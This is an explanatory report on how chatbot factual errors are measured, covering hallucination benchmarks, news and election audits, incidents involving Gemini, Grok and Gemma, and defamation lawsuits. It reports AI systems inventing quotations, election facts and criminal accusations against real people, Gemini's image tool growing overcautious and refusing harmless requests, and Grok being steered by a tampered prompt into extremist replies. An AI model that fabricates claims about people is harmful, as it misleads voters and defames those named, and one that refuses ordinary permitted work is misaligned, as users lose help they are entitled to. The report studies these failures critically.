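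Fable 5.2's net score of 67 and accuracy of 79% imply that it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is roughly 13% of the answers it gave, and a hallucination rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest on the current board, but they gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2. Neither is among the top three on net score, where third place is 64, so neither can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

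This is good evidence that a developer can make a capable model guess much less. But the lowest rate on the old questions, 1%, came from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question it did not know the answer to. A regulator would therefore have to look at accuracy as well.

All these scores are for models without web search, which many chatbots now use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore scores recall and search separately. It also scores faithfulness to a document and answers to questions about images. A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model may need to know what an acronym means before it can search for it efficiently.

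### Sticking to a document

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) notes that models often add details that are not supported by the documents they receive, misrepresent the documents, or contradict them outright. The software company Vectara measures this by asking models to summarize articles from a private collection. A second program, trained to detect hallucinations, compares each summary with its article and scores the summary from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

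The test measures whether a summary is faithful to its source. Suppose the Westmark council's minutes say that it postponed its vote on a rent cap. A summary saying that the council rejected the cap should fail, even if the council did reject it a week later. If the minutes give the wrong date, a summary that repeats it should pass. A good result therefore does not show that a chatbot chooses accurate sources.

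The detector also makes mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. If 20 of 1,000 summaries contained fabrications, and the detector caught 18 of them but wrongly flagged 20 faithful summaries, the measured rate would be 3.8%, nearly twice the true 2%. Whether a model met a legal limit close to zero would therefore depend partly on the detector's errors.

Google DeepMind's original FACTS Grounding test used three AI models as judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes its 1,719 tasks, each of which asks for a long answer based only on a supplied document. The judges first decided whether the answer properly addressed the request, which stops a model from scoring well with a safe sentence that says almost nothing. They then decided whether the document supported the answer. Using judges from rival companies reduces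 the risk that one judge will skew the results by favouring its own company's models, though all three could still miss the same errors.

### Splitting long answers into claims

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a damaging fabrication. Claim-by-claim tests split the answer into short statements, check each one against a reference source, and report the share that the source supports.

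A chatbot's account of the Westmark rent debate might contain 50 claims, such as when the council met and how many members attended. If 49 are true, the account scores 98%, even if the remaining claim is an invented vote. If each claim in such accounts had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the rest, only about 36% of the accounts would be free of errors. A company could then accurately report that 2% of its chatbot's claims were false, even though about 64% of its answers of this length contained a falsehood, as a critic could point out.

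A chatbot can also raise its claim-by-claim score by saying less and leaving out anything uncertain. The score depends on the reference source too, because a true statement about a minor councillor will look unsupported if the source doesn't mention that person. Claim-by-claim scores normally give a wrong middle name the same weight as an invented criminal conviction.

Stricter tests score the whole document. For its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives models 120 legal tasks and compares their work with the source documents. Work that meets every other requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. That standard is sensible for a court filing, where one invented case can do serious harm, but it would be harsh for a question about film trivia.

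### Whether the tests measure what they claim to

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the quality it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Nearly all had at least one weakness, and barely half came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

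The review gives good reason to be suspicious of benchmark scores in general, but it doesn't show that the tests described here are flawed. It covered conference papers up to 2024, so it missed newer tests and many that companies release themselves. A second reviewer rechecked only 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers' agreement was moderate.

An accuracy of 79% measured on 3,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way from chance alone. The one-point gap between Fable 5.2's best two settings is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate than the other, and a regulator shouldn't treat a model just below a threshold as clearly worse than one just above it.

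*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a deeper check, which is that tests of the same ability should give similar results and tests of different abilities should not. Jackson and colleagues provide some evidence on the second point. In 2025, MiniMax M2 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite, so AA-Omniscience was measuring something other than general ability. The comparison would be less informative today because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the index.

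Answer keys can be wrong too. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect answers, duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics in OpenAI's SimpleQA, and provides a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis also corrected faulty or ambiguous questions when it revised AA-Omniscience, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Wrong keys hardly affect the ranking of weak models, but they matter a great deal for the strongest ones. If 2% of the keys were wrong, they might account for a sixth of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 12% of questions.

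Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text, can make the model look better than it is. Bean and colleagues think it is likely on popular benchmarks even when developers act in good faith. They cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and report that models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind written by researchers. A recall test can fairly cover facts the model has read, but practice on the test's own questions raises the score without improving the model's answers to other questions.

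Keeping questions private helps prevent contamination. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions from its old set. When it launched the new set, it compared scores on the public and private questions, and the averages across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points. This shows that the two groups are about equally hard, but it is weak evidence against future contamination because developers had had little time to train on the new public questions. If the public scores are higher than the private scores in a year, contamination will be a likely reason.

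The hardest problem is relating any of these scores to ordinary use. AA-Omniscience uses questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, tested on leading models to keep the set difficult, and it cautions against applying its results to easier questions. The share of everyday questions that Fable 5.2 gets wrong is therefore probably much lower than its 12% on this test. However, the test tells models to abstain when unsure. Most users give no such instruction, so a chatbot may guess more readily in a normal conversation.

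Models can also be unreliable on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. An occasional arithmetic slip differs from an invented court case, but the result shows why one correct answer is weak evidence that the next user will get one. Average scores can hide this inconsistency. Artificial Analysis repeated its AA-Omniscience test ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall score barely changed, but that could happen even if the models got different questions wrong each time.

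### Political facts and uneven errors

Politics is not one of AA-Omniscience's six domains. Some of its law or social science questions may touch on politics, but a good overall score is weak evidence that a model can report a local candidate's record accurately. Such facts are often obscure and change quickly, so a chatbot could do very well on questions about medicine and software and still make up how a councillor voted.

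A benchmark from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, may come closer to what voters ask about. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes it as a public test of leading models that outsiders can audit. The title of the benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests a particular worry for elections, because a correction on Monday doesn't help someone who voted on Sunday. But Full Fact usually covers health and science as well as politics and immigration, so its benchmark may not isolate political facts.

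The benchmarks described here do not settle whether factual errors affect one party more than others. AA-Omniscience reports results by subject and programming language, but not by party. The closest evidence is indirect. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier, found that models predicted the votes of centrist members of the European Parliament more accurately than those of members on the far left or the far right. But this tested prediction, not recall, and models would be less accurate for a party that votes less predictably even if they knew just as much about it.

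Researchers could test this directly by asking a chatbot matched questions about each party's politicians, such as which offices they have held and how they voted on a named bill. The politicians would need to be equally prominent, or errors about one party's many little-known newcomers would look like political bias.

The test would also need many questions. Suppose a chatbot gave wrong answers to 10% of 200 questions about the Tenants' List and 16% of 200 about the Owners' Union. That gap could plausibly be due to chance, but the same gap with 1,000 questions per party almost certainly would not be. Testers should also record whether each error favors or harms the party, because a chatbot could be wrong equally often about both parties but invent achievements for one and scandals for the other.

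Abstention could itself create a slant. If a company trained its chatbot not to answer when unsure, and the chatbot was unsure more often about the Owners' Union, it would invent less about that party's candidates but also tell voters less about them. A test of partisan unevenness therefore needs to report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each party.

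## Audits of chatbots in use: news and elections

An audit tests the chatbot that the public uses, whereas most benchmarks test a model on its own. Auditors ask questions like those people really ask, let the chatbot search the web if it normally does, and have journalists or election specialists judge the replies. The results depend on the search tool, system prompt and filters as well as the model, so they are closer to what users see.

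Audits are also harder to repeat, because web pages and products change from week to week and expert judges are slow and expensive. Auditors decide what counts as a fault, and headline totals often combine false statements with missing links, omissions and unsuitable sources.

### What 271 journalists found in news answers

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked four chatbots the same 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. They used the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. The questions came from audiences' searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to how President Trump had calculated his tariffs. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. According to their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271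 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

The journalists judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its cited sources, separated opinion from fact, wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster, and gave enough context. On each point they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was an error that could materially mislead the reader.

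Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. This is much larger than the share of false answers, because one serious fault of any kind was enough. Suppose a chatbot correctly reported that a council had postponed its vote on rents, but linked to a page about bin collections. That answer would still count towards the 45%. Poor sourcing was the most common serious fault, affecting 31% of answers. Serious inaccuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%.

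The counts in the study's appendix allow a narrower measure. Leaving misquotation aside, journalists found serious factual errors in 464 of the 2,709 answers, or 17%. The results by chatbot show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
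| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of serious factual errors. It misquoted people more often than the other chatbots, and when misquotations are counted as errors, the rates for all four fell between 18% and 22%. A regulator who ranked the products by the overall figure would have singled out Google mainly for its bad links. Bad links matter because readers cannot check a claim they cannot trace, but fixing links is a separate task from making answers accurate.

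Many of the errors were outdated facts. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the chatbots still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other errors were invented, such as two quotations that Perplexity produced when asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, which the BBC could not find anywhere. Error rates also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a serious fault, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because of this variation, a different choice of 30 questions could easily have moved the overall figure by ten points.

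Each test question began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have produced some of the strained citations. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep chatbots off their sites, so everyday answers could be worse than those tested.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of the answers it tested that had a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with serious inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers. The later round probably also had easier questions, because the organizers had to choose them further ahead and so included fewer fast-moving stories. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 45% figure when it called for enforceable accountability for AI companies, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls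 for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. By then the tested products were a year old. The ChatGPT in the study ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default before the study came out.

### Questions built on false claims

Other audits test chatbots on stories that the auditors already know to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, has run such tests repeatedly. Its August 2025 audit reported that the rate of false information had nearly doubled in a year. Over the same period, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard linked to their new ability to search the web. The EBU and BBC also found a drop in refusals, from 3% to 0.5%. Both results fit the theory that a chatbot that stops declining questions will make more errors, unless its knowledge improves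 enough to compensate.

A year later, NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR ran a test whose results sounded much more encouraging. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots in July 2026.

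A reply counted as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body, and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did none of these counted as a complete failure, and one that did only some counted as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). All six rejected the premise about the monastery.

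NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. When only complete failures were counted for the AI products, chatbots failed less often than search results, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those from Microsoft's Bing usually did not.

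NewsGuard's headline was alarming and NPR's was reassuring because they judged chatbots by different standards. NPR notes that NewsGuard and a University of Zurich researcher, Morgan Wack, had separately audited some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates. A failure rate of around a quarter is poor for a reference book but compares well with a page of search links. The failure rate also depends on how auditors score partly correct answers. Asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, then warned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking. Google objected that many of the supposed failures gave useful context, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

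Google is right that few people ask about a shelled monastery. The test therefore measures resistance to propaganda but gives little indication of how often an average user encounters it. It was also small and entirely in English. In a *Nature* study cited by NPR, models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese. NewsGuard had already investigated every story in the test. A rumour that nobody has yet checked would probably be harder for chatbots, since Wack's work suggests that they do worse when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

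Some audits count citations of state media instead of false claims. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports one such finding from Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group. A citation alone does not make an answer false, since a chatbot might cite a Russian outlet to show what the Kremlin claims. For the most part, AI answers in NPR's test cited state-run and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. But the sources can matter, since Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in replies that failed than in those that succeeded.

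### How to vote, and who is standing

Early audits found that chatbots answered election questions poorly. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024 experts rated about half of several models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. The testers used developer interfaces, however, and Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* acknowledges that these do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Meta replied that nobody would use Llama 2 in that form to ask about an election.

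Answers on basic voting procedure have improved a great deal since then. The American democracy group States United checked replies from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries against official state websites. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's replies and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the group found no errors in 402 replies about registration, dates, postal voting and candidates (*AI and Elections*, 2026).

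Two changes make that zero weaker evidence of improvement. Around 2 February, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claims to check. At least 79 of the 402 replies took that form. The second round also covered three states instead of six. But ChatGPT kept writing full answers, and the checkers found no errors in those either, so the improvement is probably real.

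Accurate replies could still leave a voter poorly informed. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 89% of the time. Many of these omissions were in replies about Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and more could still file. Such omissions could also favour better-known candidates, although States United did not test for that. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39% of its replies.

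Chatbots do worse when the right answer depends on an address. Before the November 2026 midterms, the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county and examined more than 3,000 of the guides. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that 48% of the guides did not say which congressional district the address was in, and that 22% of the rest named the wrong one.

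Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presented the 48% as an error rate, but it mostly reflects guides that named no district. Out of 1,000 guides, about 480 would name no district, 406 would name the right one and 114 the wrong one, so about 11% were false on this point. The rate varied widely between chatbots. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave the wrong district for more than one address in five, while ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave the fewest wrong districts because they usually gave none.

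The guides contained other errors, so the share with at least one false statement must have been higher than 11%. ChatGPT told a voter in Missouri about a Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed two candidates for state office in Wyoming as rivals for the US Senate. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the mistakes to websites that AI had largely written. One of these sites, which put a Georgia county in the wrong district, belonged to a man who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop." A search tool can therefore repeat one site's mistake in an answer that looks researched.

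The companies responded quickly. Amazon paused Alexa's ability to write voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled such requests. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan provider of voting information. Those partnerships help mainly with questions about voting procedures and had not prevented the errors about candidates and districts.

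The harm from these mistakes varies. A voter given the wrong district will still see the right candidates on the ballot paper, though perhaps too late to read about them, but one given the wrong registration deadline may be unable to vote. Before the Scottish election of 2026, the British think tank Demos found misinformation in answers to 34% of its questions about three constituencies. According to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, the more damaging examples included wrong election dates, invented scandals and a false claim that voters needed identification at polling stations. Companies may have prepared less carefully for Scotland than for the United States.

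### The claim that chatbots are wrong 90% of the time

In 2026, Forum AI, a company that has experts judge chatbots' answers, evaluated more than 12,500 responses from four popular chatbots on news and current events. Based on that evaluation, Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, reported that an answer about the midterms had a 90% chance of being materially flawed. Its headline said the tools were wrong 90% of the time.

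The second statement does not follow from the first. Forum AI counted an answer as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. An accurate, balanced answer with one link to China's Xinhua news agency would therefore count as flawed. About 15% of all responses, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited such an outlet, so errors and partisan lean probably account for most of the 90%. But the newsletter does not break down the total by type of flaw, and a legislator would need that breakdown.

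Some of the citations were hard to defend on any view. For example, Claude cited the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has. It makes sense for developers to fix such citations, but Claude's answer may well have been correct.

### Different answers for different voters

Nearly all these audits use a fresh session in which the chatbot has no information about the user. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether such information changes the answers. From July to November 2024, they asked a dozen models 12,000 questions about the presidential election almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the answers shifted, to varying degrees, when the question included a statement such as "I am a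 Democrat" or "I am Hispanic."

The researchers describe the models as sensitive to steering. The user's own words shift the answer, perhaps unintentionally, and this can happen without a developer planning it. Such answers fail the standard of treating all users alike, though they may meet the rival standard of matching each user's political lean. Auditors can also miss them. If a Democrat and a Republican ask which candidate is more trustworthy and each gets the answer they would like, an auditor who averages the two replies might find no slant.

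Answers also changed over time, so an audit from June would have described the same models poorly in August. When Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with nearly every adjective tested except "incompetent." They associated Harris more with "charismatic" and "compassionate," and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy." The researchers do not claim that the switch caused these changes.

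The study is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for its main patterns, but 16 million responses are far too many for experts to check one by one, so it is better evidence about consistency than about truth. MIT researchers have since begun a follow-up on the 2026 elections, and the early answers again varied by user. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers told the New York Times it was too soon for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. States United also tried to test personalization, using a Google account with a history of browsing sites that question election results, but Google's switch to bare links spoiled the comparison.

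### How far to trust the auditors

Auditors choose questions for different purposes, and few draw them at random from what people ask. The broadcasters picked popular searches on topics that most of them had covered. NPR picked falsehoods. The Post sampled by county, which probably gives thinly populated places far more weight than their share of voters. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but none measures the error rate a typical user would see.

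*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the institute ISD, describes 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten American states, in English and Spanish. The researchers asked 15 ordinary questions and five about disputed claims for each state, and assessed accuracy, debunking, sourcing and differences between the languages separately. A regulator could use results in this form, because a company can see which duty it has failed.

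Judges can also disagree about what is serious. Spanish journalists in the EBU study objected when ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience," because the source had suggested a lack of "preparation." Another editor might have accepted the wording. The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every fault marked as significant, which should have removed some false alarms but would not have found errors that the first reader missed. BBC journalists reported significant issues less often than the average across broadcasters (37% against 45%) but serious inaccuracy more often (25% against 20%). These differences may reflect the language, the extra questions the BBC asked or stricter judges. Having two people rate the same answers independently would help separate these explanations.

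Most of the auditors have something at stake. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU study ends with a request that regulators consider making broadcasters' content more prominent. NewsGuard's business depends on concern about unreliable sources. Anchor Change praises the AI company partnerships of Democracy Works, whose board includes the newsletter's writer. The Post has deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, though the paper still reported Alexa's errors. These interests are a much better reason to examine the definitions behind a headline than to doubt the individual errors, which anyone can check.

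The lack of a comparison with other sources is a bigger weakness. The broadcasters did not have journalists rate news articles, or a well-informed friend's answers, by the same rules. The Post did not test whether voters using a search engine would have found the right district. If people would otherwise have read something worse, a rule that made chatbots refuse more questions could leave them less informed. NPR's result suggests this can happen, at least for foreign propaganda.

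### How common serious errors are in ordinary use

The best available estimate is that chatbots answered about one news question in six materially wrong in mid-2025. Current products are probably better, but no comparable audit has measured by how much. Serious errors about basic American voting procedure had become rare by early 2026, but serious errors about candidates and districts were still common in autumn 2026, affecting at least one voter guide in nine.

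Unsupported statements are more common than false ones. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources, though only a small fraction of those were fabrications. States United mentions another study, commissioned by the New York Times, that found rates of 37% to 56%. The two results may be compatible if the second study counts whole answers. If each claim independently has a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, 38% of answers with four claims and 56% of answers with seven will contain at least one unsupported claim.

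The number of people who see these errors is uncertain. Advanced Television cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. Wilkins reports that 8% of American voters told the Pew Research Center in October 2026 that they had used a chatbot for election information, but Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI for that purpose. The higher figure may include people who saw the AI summaries in search results, which 60% of American adults say they read. Those readers have not chosen to consult a chatbot, and the summaries were less reliable than the chatbots in NPR's test.

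The audits provide much less evidence about slant than about fabrication. Journalists in the EBU study found that 6.5% of answers seriously confused opinion with fact, but the published totals do not show whether the opinions favoured one side. The case for regulating slant therefore still depends mainly on controlled tests, whereas there is direct evidence of fabrication from products in use.

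## Incidents and lawsuits

One documented failure proves that a chatbot can fail in that way, but it can't be used to estimate how often. Nobody counts the conversations in which nothing went wrong, and the failures that reach the news tend to involve famous people or shocking answers. But an incident can reveal where in the product the fault began and how quickly the company dealt with it, which audits usually miss. Both matter to the choice between requiring a check before release and imposing duties that continue afterwards.

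### Google's image generator

In February 2024, a Gemini answer about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, angered his government. That month Google also let the chatbot make pictures of people. About three weeks after that feature launched, Gemini's historical pictures went viral. They showed people of various ethnicities where this made no historical sense, and often left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google switched off pictures of people that week, on 22 February, and began restoring them in August.

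Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had deliberately tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as "football players". According to Google, it unintentionally failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

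A pre-release check would probably have caught the historical errors, because they were in the product at launch and a few dozen requests for historical scenes should have exposed them. But a tester who measured only how diverse the pictures were would have rated the feature highly. It is less certain that a check would have caught the excessive caution, because Raghavan wrote that it developed "over time" without saying whether that was before or after the launch.

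### Three changes to Grok

Grok's best-known failures of 2025 all followed changes to a product already in use. In February, users who read its system prompt found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's chief engineer blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said Musk had not been involved. He added that the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that this showed open prompts work. He was right in this case, because users could read the biased instruction directly instead of comparing hundreds of answers to find the slant.

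For a few hours on 14 May, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, added remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization early that morning to direct a particular response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

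xAI did not say who it was. If its account is right, somebody steered Grok deliberately, but the company did not. A law against steering would therefore have to say whether a developer is responsible for an employee who evades its controls.

xAI promised extra checks and said it would publish Grok's prompts, as IT-Online reports. Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. This time the cause was a software update on the night of 7 July, which brought back old instructions that changed how Grok handled other users' posts. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and that the underlying model was not at fault. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI froze the account on the evening of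 8 July, though people could still use Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

Testing the model before its release would have missed all three faults. Testing every later change might have caught the July fault, if the testers had made Grok reply to threads containing extremist posts. It might not have stopped the May change, since xAI already had a review process and someone bypassed it. Continuous monitoring would have worked better. A program that counted how often Grok mentioned South Africa in replies about sport would have raised an alarm within the hour.

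In practice, users did the monitoring, and xAI thanked them for it in July. Users are good at noticing bizarre replies, but the Westmark landlord's line about rent control would look much less odd than a mention of farmers in a reply about baseball, and could go unnoticed for months. Publishing prompts would expose the line only if the published text matched what the software sent to the model.

### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

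Gemma is a family of small Google models that developers can download and build into their own products. On 30 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma's answer to a question about whether she had been accused of rape. Gemma had replied that a state trooper accused her during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, and had supplied links to news articles. Blackburn (2025) states that there was no such accusation and no such trooper, that the campaign took place in 1998, and that the links led to error pages or unrelated stories.

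By 3 November Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Google said non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, which it was not meant to answer. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface. Google had quickly made the fault harder to encounter, but it did not announce a repair.

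Blackburn presented the answer both as defamation and as part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". The answer proves the fabrication, but her letter doesn't establish the pattern, because it gives only two examples, herself and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, and no results for Democrats. A small model may well answer yes to a leading question about anybody.

Researchers could test the charge of bias by asking Gemma matched questions about Republican and Democratic politicians who have never been accused of rape. If Gemma invented accusations against 12% of each group, that would show fabrication but not political bias. If it invented them against 20% of the Republicans and 4% of the Democrats, Blackburn would be right about both the fabrication and the bias.

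The same test, run before release, would have revealed Gemma's tendency to invent crimes, though no test could cover every person users might ask about. Google would have learned little from it, since a Google vice president had told a Senate hearing the day before Blackburn's letter that hallucinations were a known issue. It is harder to decide what rate of fabrication the law should tolerate in a product on release. Blackburn said Google should shut the model down until it could control it, a standard that, taken literally, would remove every chatbot from the market.

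### What a falsely accused person has to prove

People whom a chatbot falsely accuses can sue for defamation. In the United States, they generally have to prove that a false and damaging statement about them reached someone else and that the company was at fault. Private individuals usually need to show only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Under the First Amendment, public figures must show "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

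Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, offers no protection for text that a company's own AI generates, according to Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*. These are the main cases:

| Case | The false claim | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A radio host embezzled from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
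| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state had sued a solar company | Filed March 2025; no ruling on the claim itself |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist joined the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | The same activist committed sexual assaults and other crimes | Allowed to proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | An author was serving life for murder | Allowed to proceed in part in September 2026; complaint amended in October |
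| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | The publishers had dubious business practices | Google lost in May 2026 and plans to appeal |

In the Walters case, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it added an invented accusation against Mark Walters. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken this as fact. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and worked out within 90 minutes that it had done so again.

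Google used a similar defence in the Keene case. It told the court that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, convey facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, they will end this type of lawsuit.

So far, disclaimers have not been enough to end the later cases early. The Illinois court treated whether a disclaimer appeared at all as a disputed fact. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge (Adams, 2026) refused to consider Google's warnings before seeing evidence of what they said and who saw them. The judge added that Delaware law does not require anyone to have believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. The ruling doesn't contradict the one in Georgia, which came after both sides had gathered evidence, because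 at this early stage Starbuck had to show only that he could conceivably win.

Fault is a bigger obstacle, because a model has no intentions and a plaintiff has to show that the people who run it were at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and did not rebut an expert who described OpenAI's precautions as industry-leading. Goldman points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

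Once someone complains about a false answer, the company can no longer say that it did not know about it. Starbuck's written notices reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements in his lawsuit dates from 14 August. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says that he first complained in May 2025 and that Google apologized privately. Yet in June 2026 an AI Overview still described him as serving a life sentence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). These are allegations, and some of Keene's later examples are closer to disputes of degree, such as whether he was a drug "kingpin". To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible for the answers acted with actual malice.

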